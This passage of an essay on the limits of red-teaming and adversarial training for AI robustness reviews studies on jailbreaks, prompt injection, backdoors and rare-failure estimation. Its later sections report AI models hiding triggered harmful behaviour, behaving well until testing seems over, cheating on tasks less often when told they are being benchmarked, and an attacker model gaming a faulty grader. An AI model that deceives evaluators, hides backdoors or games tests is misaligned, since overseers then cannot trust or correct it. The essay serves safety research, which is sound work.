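The estimate is useless if testers count only failures and have found none. In 2018 the computer scientist Marcel Böhme proposed a way around this for fuzzing, in which a program feeds many generated inputs to software. He compared fuzzing to an ecologist's survey of species. Each input is like an animal the ecologist catches, and its species might be the part of the code the input runs. Most species are harmless, but the first crash would count as a new one, so the chance that the next input reveals any new species is an upper limit on the chance that it reveals the first crash. If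 a fuzzer has run ten million inputs and seen 200 species exactly once, that limit is about 1 in 50,000.

It is less clear what would count as a species for a chatbot. Testers could group conversations by the tactic the attacker used, but a jailbreak might succeed using what looks like a tactic that had failed many times before, and then the upper limit would no longer hold.

The estimate also assumes that the sampling method stays the same. Many modern fuzzers adapt by generating more inputs like those that triggered new program behavior, so their chance of reaching a particular fault rises as they run. In 2021 Böhme and two colleagues found that the standard estimates are much too low for such fuzzers, so an engineer who relied on them might stop a test that should have run many times longer. Human attackers adapt too, and there is no reason to expect the standard estimates to work better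 for them.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

A test that records only whether a model refused doesn't show how likely the model was to comply. A chatbot can answer the same message differently each time, so a message that it refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 will usually look safe in a single test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this small probability of compliance and used it to predict failures that had not yet happened.

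For each message, the researchers estimated the probability that the model would give the harmful answer. They then looked at how the highest probabilities grew as they considered more messages. Suppose the riskiest message in a typical hundred has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of getting the harmful answer, and the riskiest in a typical thousand has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in the number of messages. The riskiest of 10,000 messages would then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. In practice, the researchers fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in their sample.

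To check the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 messages asking about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 messages, they predicted the highest probability of one specific harmful answer to any single message among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 messages to predict the result for 90,000.

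The new method's typical error across all settings was a factor of about 50, and some errors were very large. A simpler statistical method was typically wrong by a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The researchers also ran a smaller, more realistic test, in which they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key piece of dangerous information. Their predictions of when the riskiest message would succeed on more than half of its attempts were correct 75% of the time.

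These forecasts provide more information from a clean run than the rule of three does. After 900 clean messages, the rule gives an upper bound of 1 in 300 on the failure rate, however likely the model was to give a harmful answer to each message. With the forecasts, a developer can distinguish a model that was never close to giving a harmful answer from one that could easily have given one but happened not to. To do this, the developer needs either the model's internal probabilities or the money to sample many answers to each message.

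The forecasts also depend on future messages coming from the same distribution as the sample. That condition was met in the experiments, because one model wrote all the messages about a substance from the same instructions and never saw the refusals. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distribution changes, and they warned that real adversaries may adjust their messages in response to the model. They suggested that developers could keep updating the forecasts from live traffic, which would reduce the problem but help less against someone who learns from each refusal. A few dozen attempts might lead that person to a wording that the original process would have produced only once in billions of messages.

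## Whether fixing failures leaves fewer of them

The argument that more human testing can guarantee robustness assumes that each time developers fix a failure, later attackers have fewer left to find. Developers have become good at stopping known attacks, but in several experiments attackers who could adapt still got through.

### What a repair can change

Suppose the weapon filter misses an oddly worded request because it has learned to react to certain words, regardless of what the message asks for. The developers could block that exact message, train the filter on many messages in the same style until it catches that style, or train it to recognise a request for help with a weapon however someone words it.

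If developers block only the message that caused a failure, the attacker can change a word and try again. Blocking all messages in that style forces the attacker to find a new tactic, but only removing the underlying weakness also stops tactics that nobody has tried yet.

All of these repairs stop the original message, so a test with that message can't show which repair the developers made. A larger collection of old attacks helps a little, because it can show that the filter blocks one message but misses others like it. But if every attack in the collection uses the same tactic, a filter that detects only the tactic will score as well as one that identifies what is being requested. To distinguish them, someone free to change tactics has to try new attacks on the repaired filter and compare the effort needed to get past it with the effort needed before the repair.

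Counting the remaining counterexamples wouldn't show whether a repair made progress either, because there are so many possible messages that blocking a billion of them hardly changes the total. A repair makes progress if attackers who adapt to it need more effort to break the system. Redwood's repairs doubled the time its contractors needed to break its classifier, but the team suspected that the classifier had only learned telltale signs of those contractors' writing.

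### Gains from many rounds

Some of the best evidence that fixing failures helps comes from *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021). Earlier researchers had tried one to three rounds of attack and retraining, with mixed results. In one study with a single round, the retrained models improved only on tests that people had designed to fool a model. Wallace and colleagues studied the effect of more rounds.

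The task was to decide whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. Paid writers composed sentences about ten paragraphs and earned a bonus for each sentence that fooled a language model but not the people who checked the sentence. The researchers ran 20 rounds of 550 sentences and retrained the model after each round. For comparison, a separate group of writers tried to fool a model that was never retrained, and another group wrote sentences with no model to fool.

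The researchers then trained the same starting model on each collection and tested the resulting models on about 1,000 sentences written by experts. For the first four rounds, the ordinary sentences produced the best model. By the twentieth round, the model trained on attacks against the updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. It was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for people. The 26% difference implies that the model trained on ordinary sentences was right about 79% of the time.

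The writers also found the updated model increasingly hard to fool, while the success rate against the unchanged model stayed roughly level. Both groups had the same chance to get bored or run out of ideas, so the falling success rate against the updated model was probably due to improvements in the model.

The gains are real but limited to the ten paragraphs. On standard tests that used other texts, the retrained models did about as well as the original model. The experts wrote their sentences without trying to defeat any particular model, so the 26% is an improvement in average-case performance. Writers could still fool the updated model in the twentieth round, and the researchers stopped there because accuracy had begun to level off.

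### When old attacks fail and new ones succeed

In 2023, researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, in 97% of games. The adversary itself lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by leading it to misjudge a group of stones arranged in a ring, a mistake beginners can easily learn to avoid. Go ought to be one of the easier settings for achieving worst-case robustness, because the best programs play far better than any human and an attacker can only make legal moves.

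KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that the repaired program never lost to the original adversary. They then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, which raised the adversary's win rate from zero to 92%. The extra training used 8% of the computation that had gone into the defence, and the new strategy was only a slight variation on the old one.

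The researchers next tried repairing the program repeatedly. In each of nine rounds, they trained it against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved program. With a modest amount of time to search ahead, the program usually beat every adversary from earlier rounds. Anyone who tested the final version only against those earlier adversaries would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

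But a new adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, beat the final program in 81% of games. Training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program. The adversary from the last round won 42% of games even when the program searched very deeply (65,536 steps per move). Both adversaries used rings again, but the rings differed in size and in the stones inside them. These differences matter little to a human player, but the program had to learn each variation almost separately.

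The nine rounds of repairs made some attacks much harder but did not remove the weakness those attacks relied on. When searching 4,096 steps per move, the unrepaired program lost 97% of games to the original adversary, while the final program lost 4% to the new adversary.

Tseng and colleagues also tried to remove the cause of the ring weakness. Some people had suspected KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board in small local patches and so might misread a large ring. The researchers trained a strong program with a different type of network, but a ring adversary still beat it in 78% of games. They now suspect the cause is that these programs learn by playing against copies of themselves. They also found an attack on KataGo that didn't involve rings, so fixing the ring weakness completely would still have left the program beatable.

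They concluded that a large and varied enough supply of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, because defending against any fixed attack took little computation. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Human testers, however, produce attacks slowly.

Language models have since shown the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Some protect against jailbreaks, and others against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI system reads on a user's behalf. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, usually after testing against a fixed list of known attacks or a standard attack program.

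Researchers, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence they tested. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. One model trained to resist prompt injection failed against 2% of a standard set of attacks and 96% of the adapted ones. Another model, trained to resist jailbreaks, failed every time.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants. Participants and an automated search both attacked one set of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Adding protective instructions to a model's prompt blocked particular messages but did not measurably change which kinds of attack worked.

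The defences may still have made attacks harder, but the researchers did not measure this. They wanted to know whether each defence could fail, so they allowed themselves a lot of computation. Most of the defences were also research prototypes that had not gone through many rounds of repair.

Nasr and colleagues attributed the weakness of the models trained on attacks to the use of examples collected beforehand. In research on image classifiers, adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when the attacker keeps searching for new failures while the model is learning, and then only against the kinds of attack in that search. OpenAI has since used a training loop with an automated attacker, GPT-Red.

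### Progress that a later version can lose

A developer may make a model more robust and then lose the gain in the next release. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three of Anthropic's models on 7,826 harmful requests, using two automated attacks. One revised its attempts based on the model's replies, and the other reworded each request persuasively once, without using any replies. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges from different companies found the answer harmful.

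| Model | Both attacks combined | Adaptive attack | Single persuasive rewording | Attempts that got any reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.76% | 8.52% | 3.00% | 91.0% |
| Fable 5 | 2.72% | 5.02% | 0.42% | 56.1% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.19% | 8.75% | 7.63% | 76.4% |

Fable 5 failed less than half as often as Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, failed most often. The models also failed on different subjects. Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware, where 26.7% of attempts succeeded, compared with close to zero for both Fable models. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. Fable 5 did worse than the other two on misinformation.

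Fable 5.1 seems to have a new weakness alongside a successful repair. The adaptive attack's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% for Fable 5 to 5.49% for Fable 5.1, while the success rate of persuasive rewording rose about eighteenfold. A developer who checked only the known child-safety problem would have seen clear progress and missed the increase.

However, Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with one open model and, some months later, attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer one. A better attacker could account for part of the increase. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised the success of both attacks by similar amounts and should not have made child-safety failures rarer. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the newer attacker might be better at persuasion in particular. Franco trusts the direction of the change more than its size and has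 not retested Fable 5 with the newer attacker.

Fable 5's advantage under the adaptive attack also came largely from not replying, which happened in 44% of all attempts. Among attempts that got a reply, the adaptive attack succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Not replying protects against misuse, but it doesn't show that a model can answer safely. Franco tested only harmful requests, so the results don't show how many harmless ones each model would have left unanswered.

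The study can't isolate the effect of repair, because Anthropic may have changed many other things between versions. Franco also tested the models without the additional filters and monitoring that a company may use in a finished product. Still, the results show that even if one version passes a test, the next may not. Old, standard disguises, such as encoding a request, remained ineffective in the two models on which Franco tried them, succeeding in at most 0.17% of nearly 47,000 attempts per model.

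### Whether finding flaws uses them up

Software engineers have argued about the same problem for more than 20 years. If a program has a limited number of security flaws, finding and fixing them should make the rest harder to find and eventually leave few or none. But if the number is very large, people may keep finding flaws at the same rate indefinitely.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, searched a public database of software flaws for signs that the supply of undiscovered flaws was being depleted. He found no clear fall in the rate of discovery for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped flaws from many programs by the year in which they first appeared, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. He could not rule out that the rate stays constant for years, even though he had chosen his assumptions to favour depletion. But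 some of his samples were small, and the database often didn't record accurately when a flaw had entered a program.

Ozment and Schechter answered in *Milk or Wine* (2006) with a more careful study of one system, OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They traced each flaw through the source code to find when it had first appeared. Of the 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 had been there from the start. People reported 58 of these in the first half of the period and 28 in the second.

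That is good evidence of a decline, but the decline was slow. Half of the older flaws that people eventually found had survived for at least 2.6 years, and a statistical model suggested that about a third of the original flaws were still undiscovered at the end. Ozment had previously estimated a faster decline, but he added a note to *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* telling readers to use the slower estimate. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. They found that both became less vulnerable over time, although newer code was not necessarily more secure.

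Neither side of the original dispute could measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Reports may fall because few flaws remain or because researchers have moved on to a more interesting program. Reports may also hold steady as the flaws run out, if more people join the search each year. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that they would need to know the searchers' effort and skill to say how much harder the flaws had become to find.

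Automated testing makes effort easier to measure. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed tests of almost 300 programs in which software generated huge numbers of inputs. With twice as many machines, a tester could find the same flaws in half the time. But finding each additional flaw in the same time required multiplying the number of machines, perhaps doubling it. This fits Anderson's 1/t pattern, since a discovery rate that falls as 1/t yields about the same number of new flaws each time the total testing time doubles.

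In their illustration, a company no longer finds flaws with 25,000 machines, so it runs 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. To find five more in a month with the same software, an attacker would need 250 million machines. An attacker with only twice as many machines as the company would expect to find less than one. Because the number of machines needed grows exponentially with the number of new flaws found, it is hard for a developer to find every flaw, but a developer who has searched harder than any attacker can is also protected.

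Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by speeding up the clock on recorded tests, and their largest simulations were far smaller than the illustration. The protection also depends on the attacker using the same software, because a better method can find flaws the old one would almost always miss.

According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, a search of Firefox with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws. Mozilla then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and fixed another 271 in a single release in April 2026. Shi and colleagues had found that Firefox became less vulnerable in the years up to 2020, so a falling rate of discovery evidently didn't mean that people were close to finding the last flaw. Some of the 271 may have entered the code after 2020.

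*Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, published by The Next Web, quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can at last find all of them. Mozilla added that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen. Holley may be right about a fixed body of code, but we can't tell from the 271 discoveries how many flaws are left, because a better tool might find none or several hundred more.

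AI developers face an additional difficulty because retraining a neural network can invalidate earlier test results. A software patch usually changes only a small part of a program. At least 61% of the code in the last OpenBSD version that Ozment and Schechter studied was unchanged from the first, so earlier inspection of that code remained useful.

### Conditions that favour depletion

Fixing failures is most likely to eliminate them all when the system does a narrow job. Wallace and colleagues had around 700 training sentences for each of their ten paragraphs, enough to cover much of what a writer might think to ask about that paragraph. Nobody could collect examples that densely for everything people might say to a chatbot. But a narrow job isn't sufficient. Go is far narrower than conversation, and the Go program was still beatable after nine rounds of repair.

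It also helps if most failures share a few causes that developers can identify and remove. Nearly all the reliable attacks on the Go programs used rings, so fixing this weakness would have stopped most of them at once. Training on examples of rings did not fix it. Developers of ordinary software can sometimes address a whole class of flaws directly. For example, OpenBSD's team changed how the system protects and arranges memory, which made even undiscovered flaws less damaging. Developers of language models seldom understand the cause of a jailbreak well enough to do the same.

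Frequent retraining helps because testers have to look for new tactics once the old ones stop working. In the experiment with paragraphs, attacks on the regularly updated model produced better training data than attacks on the unchanged one. But retraining is useful only if testers can find new failures fast enough.

Of these conditions, a chatbot's developer has the most control over how often it retrains the model. But the UK institute kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, often within hours, despite OpenAI's repairs. If the time needed to find one had risen steadily to weeks, that would have been good evidence that the repairs were together making jailbreaks harder to find.

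## Failures that human testers cannot find

The argument that more testing can guarantee robustness also assumes that testers can find any failure that later attackers or ordinary use will trigger. That assumption is false if finding a failure takes more searching than people can do, if the failure depends on an input that nobody can construct, or if it disappears during testing.

### More search than people can do

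In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a language model trained to attack other language models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains that human testing is slow and can't supply attacks in the number and variety needed to train a robust model. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection (planting instructions in what an AI system reads).

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red* how OpenAI trained the attacker and its targets together. Each exercise starts with an ordinary task for the target, such as searching the web, and a harmful goal for GPT-Red, such as making the target leak private data. GPT-Red can usually alter one thing the target will read. It tests drafts on the target and revises them before submitting a final version. GPT-Red earns a reward if the final attack works and follows the rules, while the target earns one for resisting the attack and finishing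 its task. Both models then learn from the result, so once the targets can resist an old method, GPT-Red has to find a new one.

OpenAI built an attacker model, GPT-Red, from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation on it as on the reinforcement learning of its recent flagship models. In early trials against a single target, GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as Redwood's contractors had. Training it against many different targets made it search for weaknesses specific to each.

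OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by rebuilding scenarios from a 2025 public competition. None of these scenarios had been part of GPT-Red's training. With GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. GPT-Red must therefore have succeeded in at least four-fifths of the scenarios in which people failed.

Part of the gap comes from being able to test drafts. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better when it could practise on the target. Wallace and colleagues warn that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never tries. The comparison did not measure that ability, since the scenarios were fixed in advance.

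OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The results depend heavily on who or what was attacking.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Replay of the attacks people wrote for the 2025 competition | Resisted all of them |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, placed in messages to the model | Failed on 0.05% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Failed on less than 4% |
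| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task left out of training | Resisted from just over 50% to 89%, depending on the test |

A developer who had only the human attacks would have reported a perfect score. The last row somewhat understates GPT-5.6's robustness, because grading errors and ambiguous cases keep any model from scoring 100%. Even the 0.05% is one success in 2,000 attempts, which software can make quickly.

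OpenAI hopes this process will reinforce itself. A more robust model is a better training opponent for the next attacker, which then produces better training data for the next model. One training run provides some evidence for this, since later versions of the attacker were nearly always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the target. OpenAI's models also became steadily more robust over the six months in which it used GPT-Red and its forerunners. But Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved", and GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injection. The UK AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, despite OpenAI's large automated search for them.

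### What safety against people is worth

If a developer shows that skilled people need 500 hours to break a system by hand, that is weak evidence of how well the system would resist an attacker whose software can try thousands of drafts overnight. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, but attackers don't need it to do better than people working by hand. GPT-5.5 did so in the competition's scenarios with only a way to practise on the target. A guarantee that assumes attackers work by hand may therefore stop being true when better tools appear, even if the system never changes.

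GPT-Red may give OpenAI time to fix flaws before outsiders find them, but only while it stays ahead of outsiders' tools, and only for the kinds of attack it practises.

People remain useful for thinking of new kinds of attack and for checking the results of automated attacks. In one exercise, an attacking model found that it could "win" by asking for a reply in Chinese, because the target had been told not to use Unicode symbols and the automatic grader counted Chinese characters as a violation. A person would see at once that the test was faulty.

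### A trigger that nobody can construct

More computation doesn't help if the input that causes a failure is practically impossible to produce. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* discusses an example of Christiano's based on RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. It is the product of two large prime numbers that nobody is known to have found.

A model could behave well on every input except those containing the two prime factors of RSA-2048, which make it do something catastrophic. The model can easily recognise the primes by multiplying them and comparing the result with RSA-2048. A tester who knows exactly how the model works still can't make it fail without first factoring the number. The chance of guessing one of the primes is less than one in 10³⁰⁰.

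In every test that anyone can run, this model behaves exactly like a safe one. Developers can't use adversarial training to fix the failure, because nobody can give them an example of it. But someone may one day factor RSA-2048 and publish the factors, and the model may then read them. The failure rate would have been practically zero, and the rule of three would have bounded it correctly, until the publication changed what the model was likely to read.

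The same problem arises with any condition that is easier to recognise than to bring about. A model could fail only when it sees a certain date, which testers can fake, or detailed news of events that haven't happened yet, which is much harder to fake convincingly. It could even fail only on a text whose SHA-512 hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) consists entirely of zeros. Such a text very probably exists, but nobody knows how to find one or prove that it exists. A tester who discovered this rule therefore couldn't show that the failure would ever occur.

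Testers who can look inside the model have a better chance of finding a hidden rule. If they find a part that multiplies two numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048, they can remove that part without knowing RSA-2048's prime factors. A hidden rule is much more dangerous if neither testing nor inspection can reveal it.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can detect

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company wants a backdoor that lets it get any loan approved by slightly changing the application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

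Their first method uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The company adds a signature check to an honestly trained model, so that a valid signature hidden in the application changes the decision. A tester who can query both the original and altered models can't feasibly find any input on which they differ. Even a tester who has seen several triggers can't make a new one.

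The proof assumes only that the signatures are secure and that the tester's computing power is limited, so it applies to GPT-Red as much as to people. Further training may not remove the backdoor either, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to make it survive the small adjustments made during training.

Someone who examined the altered model's internal workings might still notice the signature check. The second method prevents this for a simple type of model called random Fourier features, whose training starts by drawing random numbers. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but secretly chooses numbers that only look random. No efficient procedure can detect the backdoor, even given the finished model, the training data and those numbers. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions)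 are hard to solve, as cryptographers believe. A similar result, under a different assumption, covers neural networks with a single hidden layer.

These results also limit what anyone can certify by examining a finished model. Suppose a training method always produces perfectly robust classifiers. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, they can produce classifiers for which any input can be changed slightly to produce a wrong answer, and no efficient check can tell these classifiers from the robust ones. An efficient check that reliably rejected the backdoored classifiers would therefore reject nearly all the robust ones too.

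But these theorems assume a dishonest trainer, and the version that withstands inspection covers much simpler models than a chatbot. The bank could block the second method by supplying the random numbers itself. It could also add random noise to each application before the model reads it, which can disrupt the trigger if the bank knows roughly how much the trigger changes an application. The results are a much bigger problem for a customer who receives a finished model from a stranger than for a developer who controlled the training from the start.

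### Whether ordinary training could produce such triggers

A developer might reply that nobody is sabotaging its models and that training would not produce such a trigger by accident. Accidental cryptographic triggers do seem unlikely, because no training example contains the factors of RSA-2048, so training never directly rewards a model for looking for them.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument for one kind of sabotage. The attacker adds examples to the training data, some pairing a trigger with a harmful response and others containing neither, and the model learns from them a rule for when to respond harmfully. If a training procedure can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. The attacker can't install a rule this way if it is too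 hard for any efficient procedure to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was simple, the attacker could install the backdoor and the defender could reconstruct it, and both became more successful with more examples. When the secret was cryptographically hard, neither did better than chance.

The theorem offers testers limited reassurance, because the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and testers who don't know that a backdoor exists have none. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the model's weights, tampers with the random numbers used in training, or uses the secret to design training inputs. It doesn't rule out the RSA-2048 example either, in which anyone can know the rule and only the trigger is hard to find.

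Simple triggers can be hard to find too. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers planted triggers in 0.1% of the pretraining data for small models. In models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, the backdoor survived later training on only clean data. Without the trigger, the models gave the planted response in at most 0.06% of samples, and never on a standard set of ordinary requests. The researchers didn't try to remove the backdoors with adversarial training, but testers who didn't know the trigger would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor.

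Standard attack software can also miss a backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) found that a common attack on image classifiers pushes a picture towards the nearest wrong answer, which may not be the one the backdoor produces. So if the attack never produces the backdoor's answer, that isn't evidence that the classifier has no backdoor.

Hubinger worried about a different route that needs no saboteur. A model might come to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend, understand that they would retrain it if they noticed, and behave well until it saw a sign that testing was over. The model could choose that sign by reasoning about its situation, so training would not have to reward any particular one. The RSA-2048 version remains a thought experiment, but a model that can tell a test from real use doesn't need a cryptographic trigger.

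### Failures that disappear under test

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared and then to do something harmful. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the harmful behaviour survived safety training, which included supervised training, training from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

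When a model has a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, testers who don't know the trigger find only inputs that set off the behaviour by accident. If the developers train the model to behave well on those inputs, it may learn to misbehave only on the exact trigger. Testers then take longer and longer to find a failure, which normally suggests that repairs are working, but anyone who knows the trigger can break the model as easily as before.

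*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that if developers can't remove deception they know about, they are even less likely to remove deception that arises by itself. That doesn't necessarily follow, because Hubinger and colleagues deliberately tied the behaviour to a precise trigger, whereas an unplanned tendency might show up in many situations and so be easier to find. It could also be harder to remove, if the model understood what the developers were trying to do. The experiment shows that adversarial training can hide a failure, but not how often this happens in models that nobody deliberately trained to deceive.

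Current models often recognise when they are being tested, and this can affect their choices. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to examine transcripts from its safety audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, Anthropic judged that the model had recognised that it was being tested and that this had influenced a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. The 43% figure makes good behaviour in the audit weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It isn't a rate of hidden misbehaviour, because, as cheema complains, Anthropic hardly estimated how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

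A small experiment suggests how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could cheat on by taking a shortcut. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single task. Still, a developer who tested Fable 5.2 only with the extra line would have seen about a fifth of the cheating that occurred without it.

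More hours of testing don't solve this problem if the tests remain recognisable. Hubinger pointed out that statistical guarantees require training and deployment to have no detectable differences, which is especially hard to achieve when the model searches for them.

### Searching over descriptions and internal states

Relaxed adversarial training was meant for failures like the RSA-2048 example, because the adversary can offer the description "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" as a pseudo-input. An overseer, which could be people assisted by AI, then estimates how likely such an input is in deployment and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it gets one. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of the risk:

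P(unacceptable behaviour) ≈ P(the situation occurs) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given the situation)

If there is a 1% chance that the model will read the factors once deployed, and a 90% chance that it will then misbehave, the estimated risk is 0.9%. The developers can train the model to reduce this estimate without knowing the factors.

But nobody can check the 90% by running the model on such an input. The overseer has to infer what the model would do from its internal workings, using methods that a deceptive model can't fool. The overseer also needs a realistic idea of what the model will encounter in deployment. Hubinger presented these as conditions for success and did not claim to know how to meet them.

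Latent adversarial training is a more practical version of the idea. A language model turns text into activations, the numbers it computes internally, and then turns those into an answer. Ordinary adversarial training changes the text, while latent adversarial training changes the activations directly and trains the model to behave well anyway. In the RSA-2048 example, the attacker might be able to switch on whatever internal signal means that the factors are present, without having the factors.

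In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) used a targeted form of latent adversarial training, in which the attacker pushes the model towards a particular harmful answer. They trained on prompts each paired with a harmless and a harmful answer, and found that the method helped remove planted backdoors even when they didn't use the trigger. This is an advantage over the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*.

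The targeted form still requires developers to know roughly what harmful behaviour to look for. An attacker that finds no harmful change to the activations may also have missed one, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust. Some of the changes it does find may not correspond to any text that anyone could write, in which case the model is learning to handle situations that can't occur.

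### Estimating the chance of a failure nobody has found

Researchers can sometimes estimate how likely a failure is without finding an example of it. SHA-256, another hash function, turns any text into one of 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. Nobody can feasibly find a text that gives a chosen output, but because the outputs behave as if they were random, a random text has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of giving it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton of ARC, the research centre that Christiano founded, looked for ways to make similar estimates for neural networks.

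"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested methods for estimating how often three very small language models produce rare outputs, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To learn the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually have found no examples.

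Their first approach, importance sampling, chooses inputs in a way that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for this. If an output normally occurs once in a million inputs and the new way of choosing makes it 10,000 times more common, researchers see it about once in 100 inputs. They then count each occurrence as one ten-thousandth to recover the original probability. In general, if p(x) is the original probability of an input x and q(x) is its probability under the new way of choosing, each occurrence counts as p(x)/q(x).

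Importance sampling still has to find examples of the rare output, so it is at least as hard as adversarial testing. Activation extrapolation, the other approach, doesn't need any examples. The better of its two versions runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the activations and splits each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 records, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

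Importance sampling gave the better estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. This is disappointing for anyone hoping to estimate how likely failures are when testers can't find them, because importance sampling depends on finding them. Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because developers could train a model to lower its estimate. Training a model to lower the importance sampling estimate would amount to ordinary adversarial training.

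Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton's comparison relied on true probabilities that a developer wouldn't know in practice. Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest outputs, so it estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring method couldn't handle zeros, so they used the true probabilities to adjust every method's estimates.

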